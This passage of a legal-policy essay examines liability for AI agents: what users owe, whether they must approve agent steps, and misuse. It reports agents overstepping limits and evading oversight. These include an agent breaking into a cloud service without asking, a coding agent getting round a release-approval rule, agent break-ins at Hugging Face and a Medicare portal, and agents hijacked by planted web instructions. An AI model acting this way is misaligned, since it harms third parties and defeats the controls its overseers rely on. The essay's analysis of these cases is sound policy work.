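Professionals can check an agent's work only while they still know how to do it themselves. IMDA's framework warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over the junior tasks that new staff used to learn from. It recommends that organisations identify the core skills for each job and give staff enough practice to keep them. Otherwise, a law firm could require a signature on every filing but gradually run out of people who can spot a false citation.

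### A freelancer with a client's mailbox

Suppose a freelance event planner is organising a conference for a small company, which has given her the login to its events mailbox. She wants an agent to answer guests' questions and order lunch for 80 people, paying with her own business card. She has no technical training.

| Duty | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Purpose and instructions | State the task and give the true budget, £900 |
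| Suitable agent and task | Pick an agent sold for handling email, and answer questions about allergies herself |
| Access, money and authority | Let it read and reply but not delete, cap the card at £900 and disconnect both after the event |
| Security | Use a strong password and two-step login, and leave the safeguards on |
| Right to share | Get her client's written permission before connecting the mailbox |
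| Reports and records | Keep the instructions and receipts, and tell the client and the agent's company about any harm |
| Personal obligations | Check the expenses before they go into her tax return |

She doesn't need to understand how the agent works to do any of this. If the product doesn't let her block deletion, she should consider whether to connect the agent to the only copy of a client's correspondence.

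Suppose the planner does all this and the agent sends the caterer the full guest list, including home addresses. The agent chose that step, so its company should be responsible for it. The planner must still tell her client without undue delay, as data protection law requires of a processor that discovers a breach.

Now suppose the agent works perfectly, but she never asked her client for permission. The client discovers that another company has been handling its guests' messages for a month. That company had no way of knowing that the mailbox was not hers to share, so she alone is responsible for the breach. Her lack of technical training is no excuse, because she didn't need any to know that the mailbox belonged to her client.

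## Whether users must watch the agent and approve its steps

None of the event planner's seven duties requires her to watch the agent while it answers her client's guests. People disagree more about whether the law should add such a duty than about any of the seven. Supervision can mean following what an agent does and stepping in when it goes wrong, or approving individual steps before the agent takes them. Several providers of coding agents already say in their terms that they expect users to check the agent's work. But data from 2026 suggest that people are bad at approving a long series of small steps, which is what many agents ask them to do.

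### What Alice could have done

Alice, the user in IMDA's hypothetical, told her agent to ask before any sensitive step so that she could supervise it without having to watch it. The agent recognised that it was a sensitive step to break into the cloud service holding the document with her card details, but it went ahead without asking because she was asleep and her midnight class might fill up.

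In the IMDA working group's case, Company Y supplied the agent and Z was the cloud provider. An attack succeeded despite Z's industry-standard security and prolonged an outage at the service. Z wants compensation for its losses, and so do the customers who suffered identity theft after the agent exposed their files.

Company Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, forbid illegal ones, and warn that the agent may do unexpected things. They also make users responsible for the agent's actions. Read literally, the terms make Alice responsible for a break-in that the agent knew it should have asked her about. Whether a court would enforce them against a consumer is a separate question from whether Alice was careless.

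The working group said that a reasonable user in her position might add safeguards to the instructions, which she had done, or monitor the agent to keep it from doing anything unsafe. The group hesitated over monitoring. A general-purpose agent can do a great deal by default and may act unexpectedly at any moment, so monitoring it could mean watching it all the time, and the burden would grow with every task she gave it. Better instructions might not have helped either, because the agent's written reasoning suggests that it would have ignored them too.

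If users had a duty to monitor their agents, Alice would have had to stay up until midnight to watch hers book a class, and she would have gained little by using it.

The group also heard about a real coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's permission to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval rule and released the fix. Approval is a safeguard only if the software blocks the step until someone approves it, and users can't build that themselves.

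### What a watching user can catch

The best argument for a duty to watch is that only the user knows what they want. If Alice asks for a class on Tuesday and the agent starts to book Thursday, the software may not detect the mistake, but she would notice at once. Correcting the date then would take her a few seconds, while getting a refund later could take weeks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this. It analysed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to correct it or supply missing technical context. The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if an agent took 1,000 actions a week, users who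 had to check only the irreversible ones would check about eight. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for agents that mainly send messages, since about half of the actions studied were software engineering.

The first argument against requiring users to watch an agent is the speed and volume of its work. Claude Code's median stretch of work lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and by August Anthropic was describing newer models as suited to running for hours. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and it would be hard to hold them legally at fault for looking away.

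Users also often have little understanding of what they are watching. Alice can tell Tuesday from Thursday, but she may not be able to tell a command that opens her document from one that breaks into a server. Even if she had been awake, she might have watched the whole attack without realising what it was. The errors a layperson can easily catch are mostly about what the user wanted, and those tend to harm the user. The steps that harm strangers are often technical, and the company is better placed to catch them.

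### How well people check an agent's steps

Claude Code used to ask its users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

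The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the research on attention that led the Law Commissions to free drivers from watching a self-driving car.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own employer's database. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the danger in the commands was meant to be obvious. A developer at work may well do better than 13.6%, but probably not well enough for the law to treat approval as a reliable safeguard. The automated check isn't fully reliable either, since it let through about one dangerous command in nine.

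Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each mode.

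Many users had already stopped approving each step, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Many users would therefore routinely breach a legal duty to approve every step, and many others would comply only by clicking "approve" without reviewing the step.

People who review finished work can also become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by humans did not rise.

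The agents may have improved, and the reviewers may have been right to trust them more. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and do not claim to have shown what caused the change. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience remained after controlling for the date and the size of each change, but it was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. Even in their latest reviews, the reviewers withheld approval more than half the time.

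What users are asked to approve seems to matter a lot. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes what the agent is about to do in terms of the user's goal, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Users are also asked to approve plans much less often than single commands.

Experienced users seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work, although they may also have been giving it harder tasks. It argues that laws requiring human approval of every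 action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from not having such laws, but its data do support the point. However, the data come almost entirely from programmers, who can test an agent's work by running it, and people using agents for travel or tax have no comparable test.

### The moral crumple zone

If the law made users supervise agents anyway, users would take the blame whenever supervision failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

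Some experimental evidence suggests that people assign blame in this way. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Counterparts When Both Make Mistakes*, described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one had made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. That would be a problem for users with a duty to watch, because almost any harmful act by an agent would then involve two mistakes, the agent's act and the user's failure to stop it.

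*Benavides v. Tesla* is a real case of this kind. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, leaving 67% with McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million of the $129 million total. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

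The case is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. McGee could steer and brake, and looking for a phone on the floor is careless in any car. He could have prevented the crash far more easily than Alice could have prevented the break-in. But he was also passively monitoring the car, which people do badly, and the jury heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. The jury assigned him most of the blame, but not all of it. Including punitive damages, Tesla's share is nearly three quarters of the total award.

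The verdict may still be overturned or reduced on appeal. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) page still listed the case as pending last summer, and there have been no reports of a decision since. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter innovation.

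The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. If courts accepted this argument generally, a company that made users supervise its AI agent would gain some protection from punishment whenever the supervision failed, and would have less reason to build an agent that needed less supervision.

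A German court took a different view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that Google argued that "users can check for themselves" and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

I think the court was right to reject these defences, because the person who could check a summary is often not the person it harms.

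Schneier also describes Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing in Ontario after Google's AI falsely identified him as a sex offender. People could have checked the AI's summary, but that did not protect him from those who believed it. Z's customers were in a similar position, since their safety depended on whether a woman they had never met was awake. But the German ruling concerns what a company itself publishes, so it does not settle who is responsible for an email that an agent sends on a user's instructions.

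### When the product does the evaluating

Some products now do the checking that their terms assign to the user. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the terms and documentation of several coding agents, including Cursor. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that assesses the risk of a proposed code change and can approve it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. The feature withholds approval if another AI reviewer finds a problem that needs human attention.

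Farrag and Saber think the user's duty survives on an ordinary reading of the contract. Users can delegate the checking to anyone or anything, including Cursor's own software, but they remain responsible for it, much like a restaurant owner who pays someone to check the fridges.

The comparison is less convincing when the company that imposes the duty also sells the tool that performs it. Suppose a web developer lets Cursor approve low-risk changes to a bakery's website, and it approves one that exposes customers' addresses. He never saw the change, and he bought the feature so that he wouldn't have to. He should answer for the risk limit he chose if it was reckless, and for ignoring any problem the product flagged. But Cursor designed the method that rated the change as low-risk. If Cursor were the accountable deployer, it should answer to the bakery's customers for that mistake, regardless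 of its contract with the developer. His duty to evaluate would become a duty to configure the feature sensibly and respond to its warnings.

As a professional, he may still owe the bakery more than that. Cursor's documentation states that the feature does not replace a full code review, so he can't claim he had no warning.

Another clause covers a feature that runs code automatically, without anyone reviewing it first. It makes the user solely responsible for the consequences and for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. The user therefore has, in effect, a contractual duty to watch the feature, although its main appeal is that it can run unwatched.

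It would also be hard to show whether a user had done the checking. Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation they collected that would prove it. An approval shows that someone or something pressed the button, but not what they looked at. A careful user could therefore struggle to prove they had checked, because a careless user could point to the same approvals.

GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, has a better arrangement for teams. Its agent cannot approve its own changes, and where a project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent the task can't approve them either, so someone else has to. That person might still approve the changes without reading them, as Farrag and Saber point out, and the arrangement doesn't help someone working alone.

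### Answering a handover and stopping the agent

A narrower duty would require the user to answer when the agent properly hands over a decision, and to stop the agent once they know it is causing harm. The user would not have to watch the agent constantly.

Agents already hand over decisions. Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often when a task is very complex as when it is very simple, although Anthropic accepts that it may not always ask at the right moment. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of its stops are to get approval for an action. A request should shift responsibility to the user only if it meets certain conditions:

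- It reaches the user in a way they have agreed to, and stands out from routine notifications.
- It explains in plain language what the agent proposes to do, why it has stopped and who could be affected.
- It asks about something the user is able to judge.
- It leaves enough time to answer, and the agent waits.
- It lets the user refuse as easily as agree.
- The company keeps a record of what the user saw and how they replied.

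Approval requests must also be rare enough for people to read them. A user who has already received 50 is unlikely to answer the next one properly, even if it is well worded.

The third condition rules out many of the requests agents make now. Alice can decide whether to spend £200 on a class, but she can't judge whether a line of code is safe. If Anthropic's automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. That could hand the riskiest steps to the people who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The handover would be valid only if the request explained the danger in terms the user could understand. Some steps, such as breaking into someone else's server, should not be open to approval at all.

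A user's silence in response to a request for approval should usually count as a refusal. When a self-driving car asks its user to take over, the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out, partly because a moving car can't safely pause to wait for an answer. Most software can wait without endangering anyone. In Alice's case, the agent could have messaged her at midnight, received no answer and missed the class. She would have been disappointed, but Z and its customers would have lost nothing.

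Sometimes waiting is harmful too. Suppose an agent is moving a charity's donor records to a new system and finds two versions of the do-not-contact list. It pauses and asks the manager which one is correct. Until she answers, the old system keeps sending letters to people who have opted out. If she reads the request and ignores it for a week, she should share responsibility for those letters, because only she could have answered. If she never saw it because the company sent it to an address she no longer used, her responsibility depends on whether she had been told to keep that address up to date.

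A business can fairly take on more than this. Members of IMDA's working group discussed a graduated approach, in which people monitor routine, low-risk work and deal with exceptions, but authorise significant decisions in advance. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A bank could assign trained staff to approve large transfers and give them time to examine each one. But it would have to limit how many transfers each person reviewed, or staff would soon approve them without looking closely, as other users do.

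The duty to stop an agent should depend on what the user knows. It should apply once the user sees the harm directly or receives a complaint from someone the agent has harmed, but not when the only warning is in a log the user has never opened. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post left it running for about six days after the post appeared, and would have broken this duty whether or not they were careless in setting it up.

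The company has to make the agent easy to stop. A user should be able to find the stop control without searching through settings. If the control fails, the user has done their part by pressing it and telling the company.

Alice would have had no duty to stop the agent while she slept. If she woke up to an email from Z about the break-in, she would have to switch the agent off before giving it anything else to do. If she asked it to book next week's class instead, she would share responsibility for what it did next.

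## Misuse by the user and the deployer's remaining share

The worst Alice did was fall asleep. Other users order an agent to break the law, or disable the protections that would have stopped it, and few people would want to shield them from liability. But people also call much milder conduct "misuse", and a company that would otherwise have to pay has a strong incentive to use the word broadly.

### Five things called misuse

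Suppose the owner of a gym wants to win members from the gym across the road and uses an AI agent to help. He could go wrong in five ways:

- He sets an unlawful goal. He tells the agent to break into the rival's computer and copy the membership list.
- He sets a lawful goal but knows the agent will break the law to reach it. He asks for a list of likely customers, and the agent hacked the rival the last time he asked.
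- He goes beyond the permitted limits. The maker sells the agent only for bookkeeping, and he has it write his advertising.
- He tampers with a safeguard. He alters the software that keeps the agent out of other people's accounts.
- He is careless. He asks for "everything you can find" on the rival and doesn't think about where the agent might look.

Immunity would protect users from liability for how the agent carried out its task. Users should lose that protection if they give the agent an unlawful goal, know it will break the law, or tamper with it. They should rarely lose it for going beyond the permitted limits, and never for carelessness.

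If the user ordered the break-in, he chose that step, so the immunity wouldn't cover it anyway. It counts as misuse only if he intended the agent to get into the rival's computer and knew that he had no right to be there, but he needn't know which law forbids it. He should also be liable for the damage that break-ins commonly cause. If the agent corrupts the rival's billing records while copying the list, he should be liable for that even though he asked only for a copy. But he should keep his immunity for unrelated tasks, such as a restaurant booking that the same agent gets wrong the next day.

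Knowledge is harder to judge because it comes in degrees. Almost everyone who uses agents knows that they sometimes break rules. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs. If knowing of this risk were enough to end immunity, users who had read the test results would have the least protection. The gym owner's knowledge should be enough because it is much more specific. He knows that this agent broke into a rival's computer when he gave it this task.

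Someone who deliberately avoids finding out should be in the same position. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps not to learn it. The gym owner would fit that description if he suspected the agent had stolen the last list and turned off its activity reports to avoid knowing, but not if he had simply never opened the reports.

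A user who goes beyond a company's limits should lose his immunity only if he knew about the limit, the company had no practical way to enforce it, and the harm was of the kind it was meant to prevent. If going beyond a limit always ended immunity, companies would be tempted to write ever more limits, as the Law Commissions feared carmakers would. If the bookkeeping agent libels the rival in an advertisement, the user should keep his immunity, because the agent's maker could have stopped it from writing advertisements. But an agent that gives adults advice on their medicines can't tell that the patient is a child unless somebody mentions it. A father who has read a clear warning not to use it for children, and does so anyway, should lose his immunity for the kind of harm the warning was meant to prevent, because only he could have prevented the misuse.

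The exception for tampering resembles the one for drivers who interfere with a self-driving car's equipment. The gym owner should lose his immunity if he deliberately disabled something he knew was a safeguard, even if he neither wanted nor expected harm, but only for harm that the safeguard might have prevented. Choosing a setting that the company offers is not tampering, even if it is as risky as the Claude Code mode that skips permission checks.

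Krook would go further and make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. The offence would need an exception for people who test safeguards to improve them. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that the US Department of Justice has already moved away from prosecuting outside researchers who hack in good faith.

A careless user should keep the immunity, because after almost any accident someone can point to an instruction the user could have worded better. The gym owner may still have broken one of his own duties by asking for "everything", and that may cost him money.

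*Delegation Rights* also leaves carelessness off its list of account holders' wrongs. The paper mainly proposes a right to let an agent use one's online accounts, provided the account holder can withdraw permission and the agent does only what the account holder could do. The right would not protect an agent that bypasses a website's security or exposes more of other people's data than the task requires.

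A user could lose that right through no fault of his own. If the gym owner's agent hacks a website without being told to, the website should be free to shut the agent out, but that doesn't mean the owner should pay for the hack.

### Treating a user as the developer

The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that counts even private individuals as deployers, would shift the developer's liability to users who misuse an AI system. According to the section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would count as a developer after substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. Developers would be liable for defective designs, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products.

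This works well for tampering. If the gym owner rewrites the part of the software that keeps the agent out of other people's accounts, he has in effect designed a more dangerous product, and it is fair to hold him responsible for its design. Under a similar but narrower rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer (Hennis 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*).

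The bill fits less well when a user orders a break-in. The gym owner's fault is telling the agent to commit a crime, which a suit over defective design addresses only indirectly. The misuse trigger also depends on the product's intended use rather than on whether the user acted unlawfully. Deliberately having a bookkeeping agent write advertisements is contrary to its intended use, but it is legal and usually harmless.

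A general-purpose agent has so many intended uses that what counts as misuse would depend largely on its terms, and companies would have a reason to define intended use narrowly. The bill would partly remedy this by making contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. A court might apply that rule to an unrealistically short list of intended uses.

Under the bill, misuse would not automatically release the developer from liability. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, a court could hold each liable for the whole loss. But if the gym owner was merely careless, and the developer was before the court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the gym owner from the case, which is close to user immunity.

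One exception could be very hard on innocent users. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may be liable in its place and then have to try to recover the money from it. On a literal reading, the woman who booked a room in Lisbon could have to pay for a bankrupt company's faulty agent. This would be reasonable for a business that sells access to a foreign developer's agent, since it chose the supplier and can insure itself. She neither chose a supplier nor can insure herself on a comparable scale, and a right to recover money from an insolvent company is worth very little.

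### When nobody intended the crime

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose", according to Hennis. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. These conference remarks do not bind the FTC or anyone else.

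Ferguson's approach settles the case where the gym owner orders the agent to hack his rival. It is much less useful if he asks only for a list of likely customers and the agent decides to hack the rival to get it. The agent is then following his instruction to produce the list, but nobody told it to hack. An audit trail can record what the owner typed without establishing that he is to blame for the hack.

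Hennis applies the same reasoning to businesses that use agents. If a sales team asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and it merges the records of two different people, the developer is responsible for any fault in how the agent matched them. The team is responsible for letting the agent change records without review and for not testing the instruction first.

Criminal law is harder to apply to a hack that nobody ordered. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Neither the gym owner nor the company that sold the agent knew that it was hacking anyone. The agent may have logged that it was bypassing a password, but that does not count as knowledge in law.

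Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves a similar gap. Its offence of recklessly impairing a computer still requires defendants to know that their act is unauthorised.

In September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, spoke to the US Senate about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the broader point that when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, the law as it stands may hold nobody liable (reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

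Weil's argument is strongest for criminal liability. Civil claims don't usually require intent, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thinks state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair business practices could already apply to AI companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer-access law, in a case that may test whether existing computer law applies to them too. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that the group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

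Some lawyers think the intent gap is already closing because these incidents keep happening. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it didn't know this was possible, and that after several incidents, the next one is at least "knowing". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current statute to bring charges over these hacks.

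Bailey's view seems closer to the statute. A company that runs a million tasks may be almost certain that an agent will break into something, yet not know about any particular break-in when it happens. Kajunju's argument better supports a finding of recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known and unreasonable risk. The argument also applies more directly to the gym owner than to the company if he asks for a second list after learning how the agent got the first.

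At the start of October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to change the statute. The bill would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). "Operators" appears to include ordinary users as well as companies that run agents.

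Accounts of the test for operators differ in a way that matters to users. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes operators as liable for "knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". A Chinese-language account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), reports that operators would have to know that their agent would recklessly cause such harm. Before the bill came out, Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make users liable for reckless deployment.

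Suppose the gym owner asks for his first list and has no reason to suspect that the agent will hack anyone. He might be guilty under Mills's wording, because he knows that he is running an agent. The only remaining question would be whether the agent was reckless, which makes little sense for software with no state of mind. He would be innocent under 葉's wording, but so would a user who thought a hack quite likely and went ahead anyway. A test of reckless deployment would be the easiest to apply fairly. A court could ask what risk the owner actually saw and whether it was reasonable to run the agent anyway.

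According to Mills, developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This test does not depend on what the user was thinking. It is close to ordinary negligence when used to decide compensation. It is severe as a criminal rule because a company can have reason to know something that nobody there has noticed, and because, according to 葉, Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

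Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would make claims simpler for victims, who would not have to prove what safeguard the developer should have used, but a developer could have to pay for a break-in that a user had worked hard to bring about.

### Whether misuse frees the company

If the gym owner ordered the break-in, the company can question whether it should pay for his crime. English negligence law gives it some support, because people are not generally liable for what someone else deliberately does. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief took it and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal held that the bus company was not liable to her family, even though it was predictable that someone might steal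 the bus.

The result is different when a person's duty is to guard against the very thing that happened. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole the customer's jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it.

A company that runs an agent on its own servers has a weaker excuse than the bus company or the decorator, who were elsewhere when the thief arrived. The AI company's own system receives the order, plans the break-in and carries it out, so the company has a chance to refuse at every step. If the gym owner tells the agent to hack his rival and it does, the safeguards have failed to block a request they exist to block.

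But a company can refuse a request only if it can recognise the misuse. In the case of the tenant who lied about her landlord's agreement, it would be unreasonable to make the company pay the missing rent unless the agent could see something that contradicted her, such as an email from the landlord.

The deployer's liability should depend on who chose the harmful step. If the agent chose the step, the deployer should be liable even if it took reasonable care, because that is the purpose of naming an accountable deployer. If the user ordered the step, the deployer should be liable only if it could have recognised the misuse and reasonable safeguards would have prevented it.

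The EU's AI Act has a term for part of this test, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of such misuse and take measures against them. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate misuse, so a provider can't assume that every user will read the instructions. These rules don't determine who compensates a victim, and they would not normally apply to a gym owner's marketing agent.

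The Product Liability Directive deals more directly with compensation. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which under the recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. If a defective product and a third party's act both contribute to the damage, the third party's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so a rival gym that only lost customers could not claim under it.

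Foreseeability alone would be too broad a test. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can foresee practically every misuse, because somebody will try it. If the company had to pay in every case, it would probably monitor its customers much more closely and refuse anything ambiguous. The agent would then be useless to a firm that tests its clients' security, since the firm's requests look a lot like the gym owner's.

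If any misbehavior by a user released the company from liability, the company would have a strong incentive to search its logs for an instruction it could call misuse. The rival gym might then have to pursue an anonymous customer with no money. It makes sense for the company to bear the burden of proving that the user ordered the step or disabled the safeguard, because a user who had to prove his innocence from records he doesn't hold would have little protection.

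The company's responsibility should also grow once it learns of the misuse. If the gym owner described the rival's computer as his own, the company may have had no way to tell that his first request was a misuse. If the rival complains and the company leaves the gym owner's account open without investigating, it should share responsibility for the next break-in.

### Sorting five break-ins

The table applies these rules to the gym owner. In each case, the agent copies the rival's membership list. The company runs the agent on its own servers, except where the owner alters the software on his own computer.

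| Case | Does he keep his immunity? | Should the company pay the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered break-in: he tells the agent to hack the rival | No | Yes, if it could have recognised the order and reasonable safeguards would have refused it |
| Unordered break-in: he asks for likely customers, with no reason to expect a hack | Yes | Yes |
| Wilful blindness: he suspects that the last list was stolen, and turns off the reports so as not to know | No | Yes, because the agent still chose to hack |
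| Disabled safeguards: he removes the block on other people's accounts, then asks for likely customers | No | Only if the block was unreasonably easy to remove, or the company knew and did nothing |
| Hijacked agent: a stranger plants instructions on a web page, and the agent obeys them | Yes, unless he knew and let it continue | Yes, with a claim against the stranger |

The wilfully blind owner and the company could both owe the rival money, because the agent's behaviour is still a fault in the product, whatever the owner knew. If his knowledge freed the company from liability, the company would benefit when customers learned to expect bad behaviour from its agent.

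An agent is hijacked when it treats a stranger's text, such as a sentence on a website or in an email, as if its user had written it. The gym owner didn't choose the break-in and could not have foreseen it. The company knows that agents read hostile pages, and it can limit what they do afterwards. This case is easier for criminal law than the break-in that nobody ordered, because the stranger intended the crime, though the police may never identify the stranger.

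A user might order a break-in and then claim that someone hijacked the agent. The log should usually show whether the instruction came from the user's account or from a page the agent was reading. This is another reason to require the company to keep the log and give users access to it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

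The classification depends on what the agent had been told to do, and press accounts leave that unclear. Johnson writes of the recent hacks in general that nobody at OpenAI or the other leading developers directed or asked their agents to attack anyone, or even suggested it. If that is also true of the Medicare portal break-in, it counts as unordered, and the company should answer for it. Ferguson's remarks about audit trails are a reason to want to see the actual instructions. Someone who told an agent to obtain a set of health data by any available means would be much closer to ordering the breach than someone who asked it to summarise public statistics.

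User immunity would make little difference to OpenAI here. If its own staff launched the agent, as seems likely, OpenAI was the developer, the accountable deployer and the user's employer. Immunity could matter only to the individual employee, who should keep it unless they ordered the break-in, expected it or had disabled a safeguard.

The intent gap would hinder a criminal case against the company. Kajunju's argument from repeated incidents is also weaker for a breach in June than for one today, because OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the Hugging Face breach until July. What its staff already knew from earlier tests could change that. The developer test in the Hawley-Murphy bill would be easier to meet, because OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills and so had reason to know what the agent could do. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonably weak.

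The delay in telling Australia is a separate matter from the break-in. An agent's operator may be blameless for a hack that nobody ordered, but once somebody at OpenAI knew the agent had entered a government health system, uncertainty about intent was no reason to wait.

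## When the user is bound by what the agent buys or agrees

A user who fulfills all seven duties and misuses nothing can still owe a hotel $1,900. User immunity would not cover that bill, because the hotel is claiming the agreed price of a room, not alleging misconduct.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Suppose she expected to pay about $400 and the agent spent $1,900. Contract law determines whether she owes the hotel the $1,900, and payment law determines whether her bank has to refund it.

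### Authority when the agent is software

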